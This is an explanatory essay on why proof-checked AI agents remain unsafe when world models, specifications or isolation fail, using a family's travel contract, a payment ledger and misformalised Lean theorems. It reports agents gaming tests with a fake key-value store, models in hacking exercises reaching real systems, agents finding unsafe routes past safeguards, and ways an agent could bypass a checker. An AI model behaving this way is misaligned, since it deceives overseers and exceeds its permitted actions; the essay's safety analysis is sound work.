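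An agent's checker might use the rule "After book(h, n, m) runs, the family has paid at most m euros more than before." It can apply this rule as mechanically as Split, but whether the rule is true depends on how banks, hotels and booking services behave. The hotel might add a city tax on arrival, or the booking software might send the order twice after a lost connection. In either case, the checker would have reasoned correctly from a false premise. A designer could make the rule true by defining "paid" as a number in the checker's own records, but then the theorem would no longer be about the family's money.

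### The model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call this mismatch the model gap. They write about AI agents that develop software by revising a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator judges the program against written requirements and under a model of the environment in which the program will run. The model gap is the difference between that model and the real environment. (A separate requirement gap lies between the written requirements and what people want.)

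In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable rule, so the agent's version kept only the starting number and recreated the values when a test read them. Real clients send arbitrary values, which the new version would have lost.

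A formal proof would not have closed this gap. A sound proof covers every case the model allows, so it closes what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, which arises when a test suite misses one of those cases. But if the model contains only predictable values, somebody could still prove that the fake store works perfectly.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can prove that the model itself is right. Testing the program in its real environment instead would miss many of the conditions that matter, because they are too numerous, expensive or dangerous to try, or don't exist yet. A formal specification of the real environment is another model, and a proof that starts from it can't show that it omits nothing important. A more detailed specification has the same limitation. Brian Cantwell Smith made much the same point about program verification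 in 1985.

In some cases, though, a model can leave out nothing relevant. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and should output (x + y) mod 256. If the question is only whether the circuit's logic is correct, the model can cover everything that matters, which is all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the rules of Boolean logic. Whether the physical chip adds quickly enough, or still adds correctly when it is hot, is a separate question that needs a larger model, which would have its own gap between model and world.

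A wrong world model can make a forbidden action look permitted. Krentsel and colleagues list three test runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which Claude models doing hacking exercises got into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. These runs involved no proof checker. If a checker had enforced a rule that the agent may attack only simulated machines, using a world model in which every reachable machine is simulated, every attack could still have had a valid proof.

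### Coverage and fidelity

Two of the seven assumptions behind Proof-Carrying Contracts concern the world model. The relation D(i, s, s′) from the Airlock's obligations describes what a tool's model allows. Ciliberto and colleagues write E(i, s, s′) when running the tool with input i from state s can actually lead to s′. The agent proves statements about D, but what happens depends on E. Coverage connects them, for every call the model applies to:

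If E(i, s, s′), then D(i, s, s′).

The checker's model of the world has to include everything that can happen, but it may also include things that never do. It has to cover the states halfway through a call, the states that arise if the call never returns, and changes that other people cause in the meantime, such as a price rise or a cancellation by the hotel.

Fidelity concerns the link between the Airlock's records and the world. Write R(w, s) when the recorded state s is a valid description of the world w. Fidelity requires R to hold when the contract starts, and then:

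If R(w, s) holds when a call starts, then R(w′, s′) holds for every world w′ and record s′ that can arise together during the call.

The parties decide what counts as a valid description. Suppose a trading agent records the price of a share. The parties could treat the record as valid if the market-data service reported that price at the stated time, or only if the share trades at that price now. A record that is valid under the first rule stays valid, whereas the current price may change within a second. However, the first rule lets the agent prove less.

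Coverage fails when the recorded state changes in a way the model doesn't allow, for example when the balance drops because of a fee the model omits. Engineers can repair this by adding the fee to the model. Fidelity can fail without any change in the records, for example when a hotel gives away a room and tells nobody. Adding outcomes to the tool's model doesn't help, because the model still allows the record. The parties have to give the record a weaker meaning or get the hotel to hold the room.

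A kernel could check a proof that D covers a specification of the booking service, but somebody would still need evidence that the real service follows the specification.

### A payment ledger

Ciliberto and colleagues work through a payment ledger, which shows how far a proof can go. When the agent wants to pay someone, the Airlock first writes an entry with an identifier, the payee and a spending limit. Only then does it ask the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card. Each payment therefore has three amounts: the sum reserved in the ledger, the limit that the provider issued, and the sum that the hotel has actually charged. The ledger is a valid description of the world if, for every payment,

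charged ≤ issued limit ≤ reserved.

Suppose the family's agent has paid for three nights out of its €2,000 budget, and the ledger and the provider's books look like this:

| Payment | Reserved | Issued limit | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | €900 | €900 | €870 |
| Night 2 | €500 | €500 | €0 |
| Night 3 (request still on its way) | €500 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | €1,900 | €1,400 | €870 |

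The checker uses only the reserved column. To make another payment with limit q, the agent must prove that 1,900 + q ≤ 2,000, so q can be at most €100. Since no charge exceeds its reservation, the total charged can't exceed the total reserved, and the family never pays more than €2,000.

The Airlock has to reserve the money before it contacts the provider, because a hotel may charge the card as soon as the card exists. If the ledger recorded only receipts, it would show €870, and the agent could prove that another €1,130 payment fits the budget. Once nights 2 and 3 were also charged, the family would have paid €3,000. The Airlock keeps the entry even if the request times out, because the provider may have received it. If the Airlock retries, it reuses the identifier so that the provider doesn't issue a second card.

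The Airlock's developers can help secure "issued limit ≤ reserved" by proving that their code always writes the entry first and by keeping the payment credentials where only that code can use them. This inequality also depends on the provider, which must issue the limit that the Airlock asked for and refuse requests from anyone else. "Charged ≤ issued limit" depends entirely on the provider.

Suppose the provider lets hotels exceed a limit by 10 percent. The three nights could then cost €990, €550 and €550, a total of €2,090, and every proof the agent submitted would still be valid. The remedy is to reserve the limit plus the tolerance, which requires somebody to know about the tolerance. Nights 1 and 2 would then take up €1,540, and the limit for night 3 could be at most €418.

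The proof still helps a lot, because the family no longer has to worry about everything the agent might do with a card. Their main remaining worry is whether the provider will ever let a charge exceed its limit. The family can test this, and the provider can promise in writing to enforce the limits. The protection depends on the provider keeping that promise, but it lasts beyond the end of the contract, because the reservations cover charges that arrive after the agent has finished.

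### Reported bookings and held bookings

"The service reported a booking" describes a past event, so once true, it stays true whatever the hotel does next. "The booking is still held" can become false at any time, and the Airlock may not be notified.

Ciliberto and colleagues give each recorded confirmation an expiry time and count the record as valid when two things are true:

- The booking service issued this confirmation, with this expiry time.
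- If the expiry time has not passed, the hotel is holding the room.

The Airlock can authenticate the hotel's message and store it correctly. Authentication shows who sent the message but not whether its contents are true, so the Airlock has to rely on the hotel for that. The hotel's promise lasts until the expiry time, after which the record is only evidence of what the service once reported.

The choice of meaning matters when the agency's agent asks for its €300. If the contract's goal is that the service has issued three confirmations, the proof is easy, but the family may arrive to find no room. If the goal is that hotels are holding three rooms, the proof also needs the hotels' commitment and evidence that no confirmation will have expired when the payment starts. Time passes between reading the clock and making the payment, so the records need an upper bound on the current time.

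Similarly, an agent may correctly find a mailbox empty and conclude that no message is waiting for a reply. The conclusion follows only if the mail service keeps every message until somebody has dealt with it. If the service sometimes deletes unread mail, the agent can be wrong even though it read the mailbox correctly.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

These examples bear on a dispute about guaranteed safe AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because anyone who doubted that the AI system was safe now has to be convinced that the world model matches the world. He likes formal verification and wants it included among safety methods, but he would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why.

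Other critics add that engineers don't have proofs of this kind for any physical machine. A proof about a spacecraft's software doesn't show that the spacecraft will land. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine was built to that design.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, raises a related objection about agents that learn their model from experience. Such a model can only be an approximation, because the agent has limited observations and computing power and must assume, somewhat arbitrarily, how probable each possible environment was before it observed anything.

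The greenhouse agent shows why that last assumption matters. With the values used earlier, closing the vent scores better than leaving it open only if the chance of frost is above 12.5 percent. Suppose two agents, A and B, know that frost follows either 30 percent or 5 percent of clear evenings in their valley, and both have seen frost follow one of ten clear evenings. If A initially thought the two rates equally likely, by the rules of probability it should now put the chance of frost tonight at 11.9 percent. If B was initially 60 percent confident in the higher rate, it should now put the chance at 14.1 percent. A can therefore give a valid proof that leaving the vent open is better, while B can give a valid proof from the same weather record that closing it is better.

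A proof about the environment is no more certain than the probabilities it starts from. Hibbard recommends giving up on proof for this purpose and instead estimating the probability that an agent will depart from its designers' intentions, then looking for ways to reduce that probability.

The critics are right that no proof can certify its own world model, but moving the problem can also make it much smaller. For the ledger, the problem is reduced to a few assumptions that people can test. The programme's defenders have three main replies, which amount to claims about when the problem shrinks this way.

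### Conservative models

The first reply is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that implies only that the temperature in a tank stays below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the temperature. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to allow too much rather than too little where feasible. It is also why a model must cover everything the world can do but can include behavior that never occurs.

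Ciliberto and colleagues show how this works for an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. A control routine can keep the bill within budget without predicting it, using only the highest rate at which the bill can grow and the longest time it takes to stop the jobs. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the jobs cost at most €2 a minute, and stopping them takes at most 15 minutes. The routine checks the bill every ten minutes. If it lets the jobs continue, they could cost another €50 before the next check and a full shutdown, so it stops them as soon as it finds the bill above €950.

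The same idea helps with Hibbard's objection. If the greenhouse model says only that the chance of frost is between 5 and 30 percent, neither A nor B can prove that closing the vent is better, so both keep to the fallback. This removes the disagreement that came from an arbitrary starting assumption, although the range is itself an assumption.

This reply works when somebody can state a bound and something in the world enforces it. It works less well when the only safe bound is very wide. Suppose an agent sends ordinary queries to another company's database, and one unusual sequence would crash it because of a bug that nobody has found. A model that leaves out this possibility is false, but one that includes it has to allow that any query might cause a crash, so the agent can't prove that any query is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that if the modelled outcomes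 of every call include a breach, the Airlock refuses them all, and the system is safe but useless.

Monitors and a backup system, like those proposed for the self-driving car, can catch gradual changes such as a machine wearing out, but they help much less when the first sign that the model is wrong is a payment that has already gone through.

### Systems designed for verification

Defenders also point out that engineers don't have to verify whatever happens to exist. They can build systems whose behaviour is easy to model.

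Hatfield-Dodds criticises Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers should have to verify formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what all human DNA is, and about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is unknown. The verifier would also need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

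Supporters answer that the machine doesn't have to understand biology. A board of experts could approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would check that a sequence is on the list before making it. Comparing two strings of letters is about as closed a problem as adding two 8-bit numbers.

This is the best of the three replies, but it works by changing the claim. The proof would show that the sequence is on the list. The board would still have to judge, without a proof, whether the sequence is safe, and the machine would refuse useful sequences that the board hadn't yet considered. The family's contract makes the same trade when it requires a recorded rating of at least 7. The Airlock can check the number with certainty because the contract relies on the rating model to judge whether the hotel is any good.

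The approach also requires control over the design. An agency can choose a payment provider with strict limits, but it can't redesign the visa office.

### Known physics

As far as experiments show, physicists roughly know the laws that govern everyday matter, and some defenders argue from this that the world is less mysterious than critics suggest. But nobody predicts how a robot's gripper will hold a wet glass by starting from particle physics. Engineers use separate approximations for friction, fluids and electronics, which they fit to measurements and trust within a tested range. A proof that used these approximations would depend on them, however certain the underlying laws were.

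Engineering models are still very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. That strongly supports relying on models rather than on testing alone, but it shows a low failure rate, not closed semantics.

A bridge also has no opponent searching for the one load its engineers forgot, whereas an agent's proposer searches through many possible actions and has an incentive to find the ones that look good in the model. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about coding agents, which repeatedly revise their work using the evaluator's feedback. Some of the best-looking actions will be ones the model gets wrong. This can happen without malice, as it may have with the key-value store. An error rate that is acceptable for bridges may therefore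 be too high for a checker that a capable proposer is working against.

Finally, defenders expect AI to make world models much easier to write. It probably will, but AI models also make things up. Krentsel and colleagues describe agents that assume a software interface that doesn't exist, which they say widens the model gap from within. A proof kernel can reject an AI model's bad proof but not a bad premise. Somebody has to review the world model, and the proposer shouldn't be the one who writes it.

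### From source code to human reactions

How nearly a designer can close the semantics depends mostly on whether the behaviour in question follows rules that somebody wrote and can enforce.

**Source code** comes closest to mathematics, because the definition of a programming language fixes what each instruction does. A claim that a program sorts a list correctly is therefore almost as self-contained as a theorem. Mistakes are still possible, and Hatfield-Dodds warns against proofs that treat the numbers in a neural network as real numbers, because computers round them. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3. A program's behavior also depends on the processor, and even proofs about the verified operating-system kernel seL4 make assumptions about the hardware.

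In **file systems and ledgers**, the records are often what the claim is about. If the file system no longer lists a file, then in one useful sense the file is gone. The remaining uncertainty comes from equipment and from other users, who may change a file while the agent works on it. Krentsel and colleagues mention proofs that data will survive a crash, which may assume that a storage device saves data differently from how the actual device does. A ledger of money or hotel rooms also depends on somebody outside the system keeping a promise.

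Robots act in a physical world whose rules nobody wrote, but engineers can measure it and allow a margin for error. They know a robot's weight, top speed and stopping distance, so a proof that it keeps a safe distance from a wall can be useful. The model behind the proof is good only for the conditions it was made for. Hibbard describes a self-driving car whose model includes its distance from a stop sign, 9.31 metres, but nothing about the office building where its passenger works. People designed most of that model and can understand it. He expects more advanced systems to learn models too complicated for anyone to understand, and nobody could then check that such a model covers what it should.

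**Biology** is even harder to describe, because many of its mechanisms are unknown and it is hard to set a safety margin for effects nobody has identified. Proofs about living things are realistic mainly where a designer can replace the biological question with a simpler one, such as whether a sequence is on the list of approved sequences.

Human reactions are the hardest to model because people notice what a system does and change their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without trouble. Its record may stop being a good guide to its safety if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

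A single action can fall into more than one of these domains. Sending an email changes a log, which the checker can reason about easily, but it also affects whoever reads the email. In Ciliberto and colleagues' model of sending documents, the agent has to prove only that the recipient is allowed to have the document. The model treats the document as possibly disclosed as soon as sending begins, even if delivery later fails, and does not predict what the recipient will do with it.

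The visa in the family's contract is treated the same way. Nobody could reliably model the official who decides, so the model allows both a grant and a refusal, and the contract has to hold in either case.

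## Stating what counts as safe

Once there is a world model, somebody has to write the specification, which defines the acceptable results. The Airlock can confirm that a booking respects every clause of the family's contract, but this helps the family only if the clauses describe what they wanted. Mathematicians face a smaller version of this problem whenever they translate a theorem into a formal language.

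### Misformalised theorems

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it, since a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

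A mistake like this comes to light when somebody tries to prove the statement and can't. A statement that is too weak is worse, because it can be proved, often easily. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberate example based on the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. The paper's version in effect requires only that p + q − n = 0 for two primes p and q, rather than p + q = n, and 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even n from 6 upwards. Comparator ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six correctly accepted it, because the statement is true. But the statement isn't the Goldbach conjecture. In a follow-up test of 999,998 even numbers, only one was actually equal to 3 + 3.

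Most such mistakes are accidents. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean, sorts them by source. The translator can get an explicit statement wrong, the original can leave out a detail, or the original may not say what its author meant. *h1* (2026), which describes an AI theorem prover, reports an audit of the collection that found several faulty statements. One was a version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which concerns four-dimensional shapes that resemble a sphere. It left out a standard condition on how the points of a shape can be separated, and somebody disproved it using a space that the conjecture was never about.

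Problem 728 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions was vaguely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced an AI system's proof on 4 January 2026, but the wording left nobody sure that it settled the version Erdős had in mind. Forum participants worked out which version that was, and the next day Barreto asked another AI model to extend the argument to it.

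AI models are not yet reliable judges of their own translations. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a project that formalised statistical learning theory in Lean, describes three wrong target statements that the AI failed to catch in several rounds of review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that can rise and fall. The agent kept failing to prove these statements and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends having a person review each statement before anybody tries to prove it, and rereading the statement if proof attempts keep failing.

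### How mathematicians check a statement

The Lean and Mathlib communities put the reference statement for the Riemann proof in a short, separate file that imports only Mathlib, so readers could check the statement without reading the proof's 17 million lines.

This depends on shared definitions, and Mathlib doesn't have all of them. Xena mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. These definitions come from an AI-generated library, and Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would presumably have made the theorem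 false.

A reader also has to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

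Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of a single proof. One estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, but it doesn't verify the written argument. In a simpler test, a user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof about a polynomial and asked for a Lean version, and it returned a correct proof instead of a translation. Similarly, an AI model asked to formalise a rule may return a sensible rule that differs from the original.

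*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, asked for agreed target statements for well-known open problems. Timothy Chow replied that this is much easier for a famous conjecture than for a lemma in a preprint, where an ordinary referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the prose even with a cooperative author. An agent's specification is more like the lemma, because people write it for one occasion, few others read it, and Mathlib doesn't define everyday concepts such as a good family holiday.

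### The requirement gap and adequacy

Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they have written down the requirement gap. They trace it to four causes:

- **Omission.** "Put and get values" doesn't mention that the values should survive a crash.
- **Ambiguity.** The networking team and the billing team may understand "prioritise VIP traffic" differently.
- **Conflict.** A strict speed target may be incompatible with a rule to encrypt every request, and nobody has decided which comes first.
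- **Change.** A requirement that was once adequate stops matching what people want.

The fake key-value store was possible partly because of a bad model and partly because nobody had written that a store must keep the values its clients supply. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they wouldn't have thought of that requirement either. People often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state the rule behind their judgment. They also learn what they want as they go. For example, a manager may realise only after an agent has paid its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval. A program that predicts people's judgments from past cases wouldn't solve this, because it could match every past judgment and still get the next one wrong.

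For a contract, the question is whether meeting the clauses gives the protection that the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues call this adequacy and state it exactly. As before, R(w, s) means that the recorded state s is a valid description of the world w, and C(s) means that s satisfies the contract. Safe(w) means that the world w is safe in the sense the parties intended. Adequacy requires, for every w and s:

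If R(w, s) and C(s) hold, then Safe(w) holds.

For the payment ledger, Safe(w) means that the family has been charged at most €2,000. Adequacy then follows by the same arithmetic as before, and Lean can check it.

Now suppose the contract requires a confirmed flight as well as three confirmed hotel nights but doesn't link their dates. The agency's agent books a flight that lands on 10 July and a hotel for the nights of 3, 4 and 5 July. Together, the bookings satisfy every clause, the records are accurate, and Lean's kernel is right to accept each proof. The agent can then prove that it has reached the contract's goal and collect €300, even though the hotel stay ends before the traveller lands.

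For goals, adequacy also requires that whenever the records satisfy the formal goal, the outcome the parties wanted holds in the world. If the parties defined that outcome as "the family has a room on each night between its flights", the proof of adequacy would fail, because the July bookings are a counterexample. The proof would succeed if they defined it as "the family has a flight and three hotel nights", but the trip would be just as useless.

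A proof of adequacy catches clauses that fall short of the stated protection, but not a protection that is itself badly stated. The proof is still worth having because a short description of a good outcome is easier to read than a list of clauses about records. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that an agreement can serve both parties and harm somebody else. The condition prevents this only if the parties include other people's interests in Safe.

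### Translating rules into logic

Few people can write clauses in Lean, so designers hope that language models will translate rules written in ordinary language. A translation is syntactically correct if it is valid in the formal language, and semantically correct if it means the same as the original. Semantic correctness is much harder to achieve.

Dantas and colleagues' review of 38 studies reports results from a benchmark of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Over 96 percent of the models' translations were syntactically correct, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent were semantically correct. These figures are at best a rough guide, because PDDL descriptions are not safety rules and the review gives seven of its nine main claims its lowest grade for certainty.

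*LTLGuard* (2026) tested small language models on translation into linear temporal logic, which expresses claims such as "the door stays locked until the alarm is off". A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to an expected formula. Each model worked first on its own and then with a set of aids that included symbolic checks:

| Model | Valid syntax, alone | Right meaning, alone | Valid syntax, with aids | Right meaning, with aids |
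|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 7.1% | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4% | 31.4% | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 68.5% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

With help, the smallest model almost always wrote a valid formula, but more than half of its valid formulas had the wrong meaning. Larger models would surely do better. The pattern matters more than the numbers, because a program can detect bad syntax by itself but needs a correct formula for comparison to detect a wrong meaning.

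Such a formula is often missing or hard to compare. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains that two formulas may use different names for the same thing, and nothing formal determines what the names refer to. Researchers therefore often ask another language model whether two versions agree. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), the model acting as judge was told to look for serious confusions, such as treating "the system can reach this state" as "the system always stays in these states".

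Research on the policies that govern AI models and agents has the same weakness. In *Inverting the Shield* (2026), a language model translated policies from 16 sources, including OpenAI and Meta, into rules, and another model judged the rules. The reported scores, 84.7 percent for exact matches and 90.1 percent with synonyms allowed, measure only how well the entities in a policy were identified, which is one part of the translation. An automatic filter discarded rules that contradicted each other, but it couldn't detect a wrong rule that was consistent.

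*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a more careful way to formalize an airline's policy. The system splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes a formal rule for each. A language model that hasn't seen the original then translates each rule back into ordinary language, and the system compares the result with the requirement. This is a good way to catch rules that don't match their requirements. However, the paper evaluates the rules against a model's reading of the policy, not against a formal version that people wrote independently. A wrong assumption about the available data can also produce a rule that never applies and never causes an error message.

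### What an optimising agent does with an omission

A mathematician who found a two-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture would suspect that the conjecture had been misstated, because she wants to prove the real theorem. The agency's agent has no similar reason to question the statement, since a proof about the wrong trip would get it the €300 just as well.

Omissions in contracts are also harder to notice. A wrong definition would probably have stopped Axiom's proof, but leaving a clause out of a contract usually makes the agent's proofs easier, so no failed proof reveals the omission.

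As with errors in the world model, the agent's ability to search makes this worse. Suppose 500 combinations of flight and hotel satisfy the contract, and in five of them the dates don't match. An agent that chose at random would pick a useless trip 1 percent of the time. Under the same contract, an agent that looks for the lowest price might pick one every time, because the hotel is cheapest in the week after the family flies home. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent that optimises within the clauses puts pressure on exactly the points where the clauses differ from the intended protection.

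Krentsel and colleagues add that AI agents often lack the background knowledge that experienced developers use to fill gaps in their instructions. A human travel agent would match the dates without being told.

Some evidence suggests that agents find such gaps in practice. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. The safeguards blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its agents didn't have to prove anything. But in Koomullil's experiment with Lean-checked file operations, the written conditions also didn't cover the unsafe actions that got through.

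### Looking for omissions before signing

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using an AI formalizer agent to draft the clauses from what the parties want, explain them in ordinary language, and search for results that satisfy every clause but look wrong. It might show the family the July bookings and ask whether they would accept them. This approach is useful because people are better at judging examples than at writing rules.

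The collection of open problems in Lean already works somewhat like this. DeepMind periodically runs AI systems on the statements, and a run that exposes a faulty statement leads to a revision. Mathematicians can tell fairly easily whether a surprising proof has exploited a mistake, but a family looking at a sample trip may not notice a missing condition on the cancellation terms. The formalizer can also miss the same things as the agent it is meant to guard against, especially if the same model does both jobs, and its explanation of the clauses may not match them. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't built or tested a formalizer.

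They also propose contract templates that people have already reviewed, which would do for contracts what Mathlib does for theorems. Once one family had arrived to find no room, a clause on matching dates would be added to the travel template, and every later family would benefit. A template can still be wrong for a particular family, such as one whose overnight flight lands a day after it leaves. And if the agency proposes the template, its clauses may be consistent but favour the agency in ways the family doesn't expect, so somebody acting for the family has to read the whole agreement.

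Some requirements cannot be stated formally, such as whether a hotel suits a family with small children. The contract can then name a fixed expert to decide, like the model and prompt that rate hotels in the family's contract. This gives the clause a definite meaning, but a hotel can write its description to get a high rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples, limiting the evidence it receives, and stating when new evidence justifies a new verdict. Even a predictable expert may rate hotels badly, and checking the agent's proofs will not reveal that.

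Ordinary software testing can find further mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based filter for agents' tools, warns that rules that always give the same answer for the same input can still give the wrong one, for example because an exception is missing. It recommends scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules, and mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately break a rule to see whether any test fails. These methods can't find a rule that nobody thought of.

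### Clauses that are easy to state

Two of the clauses in the family's contract are short and need no expert:

- spent ≤ 2000
- disclosed ⊆ {consulate}

The second means that the set of passport recipients contains nobody except the consulate. Both clauses limit something the Airlock records, and both make sense whatever plan the agent follows. Spending limits and lists of approved recipients also appear in many contracts, so it is worth reviewing them carefully once. "Arrange a trip we'll enjoy" has none of these advantages, because it asks for a good result instead of ruling out a bad one, and the evidence for it is what the family thinks and feels.

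Even a short clause needs careful definitions. "Spent" has to include booking fees, and somebody has to decide whether a refundable deposit counts. The agent in the example never sees the passport's contents, but it reads the family's emails. If its language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the emails too, even though every tool call has a valid proof. The parties have to decide whether that company counts as a recipient.

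## Keeping a proposal from having effects before it is approved

Even if the world model and the specification are both good, the designer still has to make sure that nothing the agent proposes takes effect until the checker accepts it.

Proof assistants meet this requirement with almost no extra work, because a rejected proof has no side effects. The search program can run for a second or a year, read its library without anyone noticing, and fail without harming anyone.

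An agent works under harder conditions. A hotel may sell its last room while the agent is writing a proof. To learn the price, the agent has to ask somebody, who then knows that it asked. A fact that was true when the checker examined it may be false by the time the booking goes through. If the agent sends someone a copy of a passport, it can't undo that. Refusing a proposal can also have consequences, since a bill becomes overdue if the payment isn't approved in time.

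### Complete mediation

The LCF architecture stops any code outside the kernel from making a theorem, and an agent needs a similar barrier around its actions. Ciliberto and colleagues take the principle of complete mediation from computer security, where it dates from the 1970s. In a verifier-gated agent, it requires every effect the agent can have to pass through the checker.

Suppose the family's ledger shows €1,900 reserved out of the €2,000 budget, and the agent knows the family's credit card number. If the agent uses the card to buy €300 of theatre tickets on a website, the family may pay €2,200, although every proof the agent submitted was correct.

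One of the assumptions behind the guarantee must have failed, and which one depends on the ledger:

- If the ledger still shows €1,900, it no longer describes the world, so fidelity has failed.
- If the ledger jumps to €2,200 while some approved call is running, and the model of that call doesn't allow for the jump, coverage has failed.
- If the ledger somehow describes the overspending and still satisfies the contract, adequacy has failed.

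The designer could try to restore coverage by adding everything the agent might do on its own to the model of every call. But then each call's possible outcomes would include the agent overspending in the meantime, so no call could have a valid proof. The designer could instead model what this particular agent is likely to do, but that would mean trusting the agent again.

### Isolation

The solution is to take away the agent's other ways of acting. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, "the agent" covers the language model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts. The isolation assumption has three parts:

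- Apart from the calls that the Airlock runs, nothing the agent does changes the world, the records or the inner workings of a running tool.
- A running tool receives only one thing from the agent, the input of the call, which stays fixed once the tool starts.
- What happens during a call depends only on the world, the records, the tool's own state and that input, and not on anything the agent is computing.

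Without the rule about fixed inputs, the tool that sends the passport could read the address from a file the agent can edit. The agent could then submit a proof for the consulate's address and change the file before the tool reads it.

In practice, the agent runs in a container or a small virtual machine. It has no network connection, except perhaps to the company that hosts its language model, and it can't reach the Airlock's files, memory or passwords.

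Isolation pays off in a short lemma. Take any tool and imagine running it while the agent is switched off, though hotels, banks and clocks carry on as usual. Write E•(i, s, s′) if such a run with input i can lead from state s to state s′. Write Eα(i, s, s′) if this can happen while some agent α is running. Under isolation, for every agent α:

If Eα(i, s, s′), then E•(i, s, s′).

This is because, whenever the tool runs with the agent present, the agent never changes the world, the records or the tool, and how they develop doesn't depend on the agent. The same sequence of events could therefore have happened with the agent switched off.

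So if engineers show that a tool's model covers everything that can happen without the agent, they have shown it for every agent, including agents not yet built. This corresponds to the toy kernel's guarantee, which holds whatever program makes the calls.

Safety does not strictly require isolation, because an agent could keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the contract. Isolation also restrains only the agent, so a relative with the same credit card can still overspend.

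Somebody has to confirm that the barrier exists, because no proof about the checker will reveal a hole in the barrier. The hacking exercises that spilled over into real systems had such a hole, and Anthropic had counted four of these cases by September 2026.

### Verifying the software around the model

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software, called an agent framework, turns the text into actions, and engineers know how to verify ordinary software. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a very small agent framework.

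They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI model as a procedure with no code. Dafny has to assume that such a procedure can return any action of the permitted type, so the proof covers every choice that any model could make. As with proof-carrying code, one proof made in advance covers every run, so the agent doesn't submit proofs.

The framework accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read only files inside its workspace, may use only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps. The framework does not carry out any other action the model proposes.

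The guarantee assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through this typed interface and appears in the formal model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, and it is the same requirement as complete mediation. The guarantee does not cover direct calls to Python, a network connection that somebody forgot to close, operating system bugs or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney therefore also recommend a sandbox, but sandboxes have bugs too. They mention a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly ten years.

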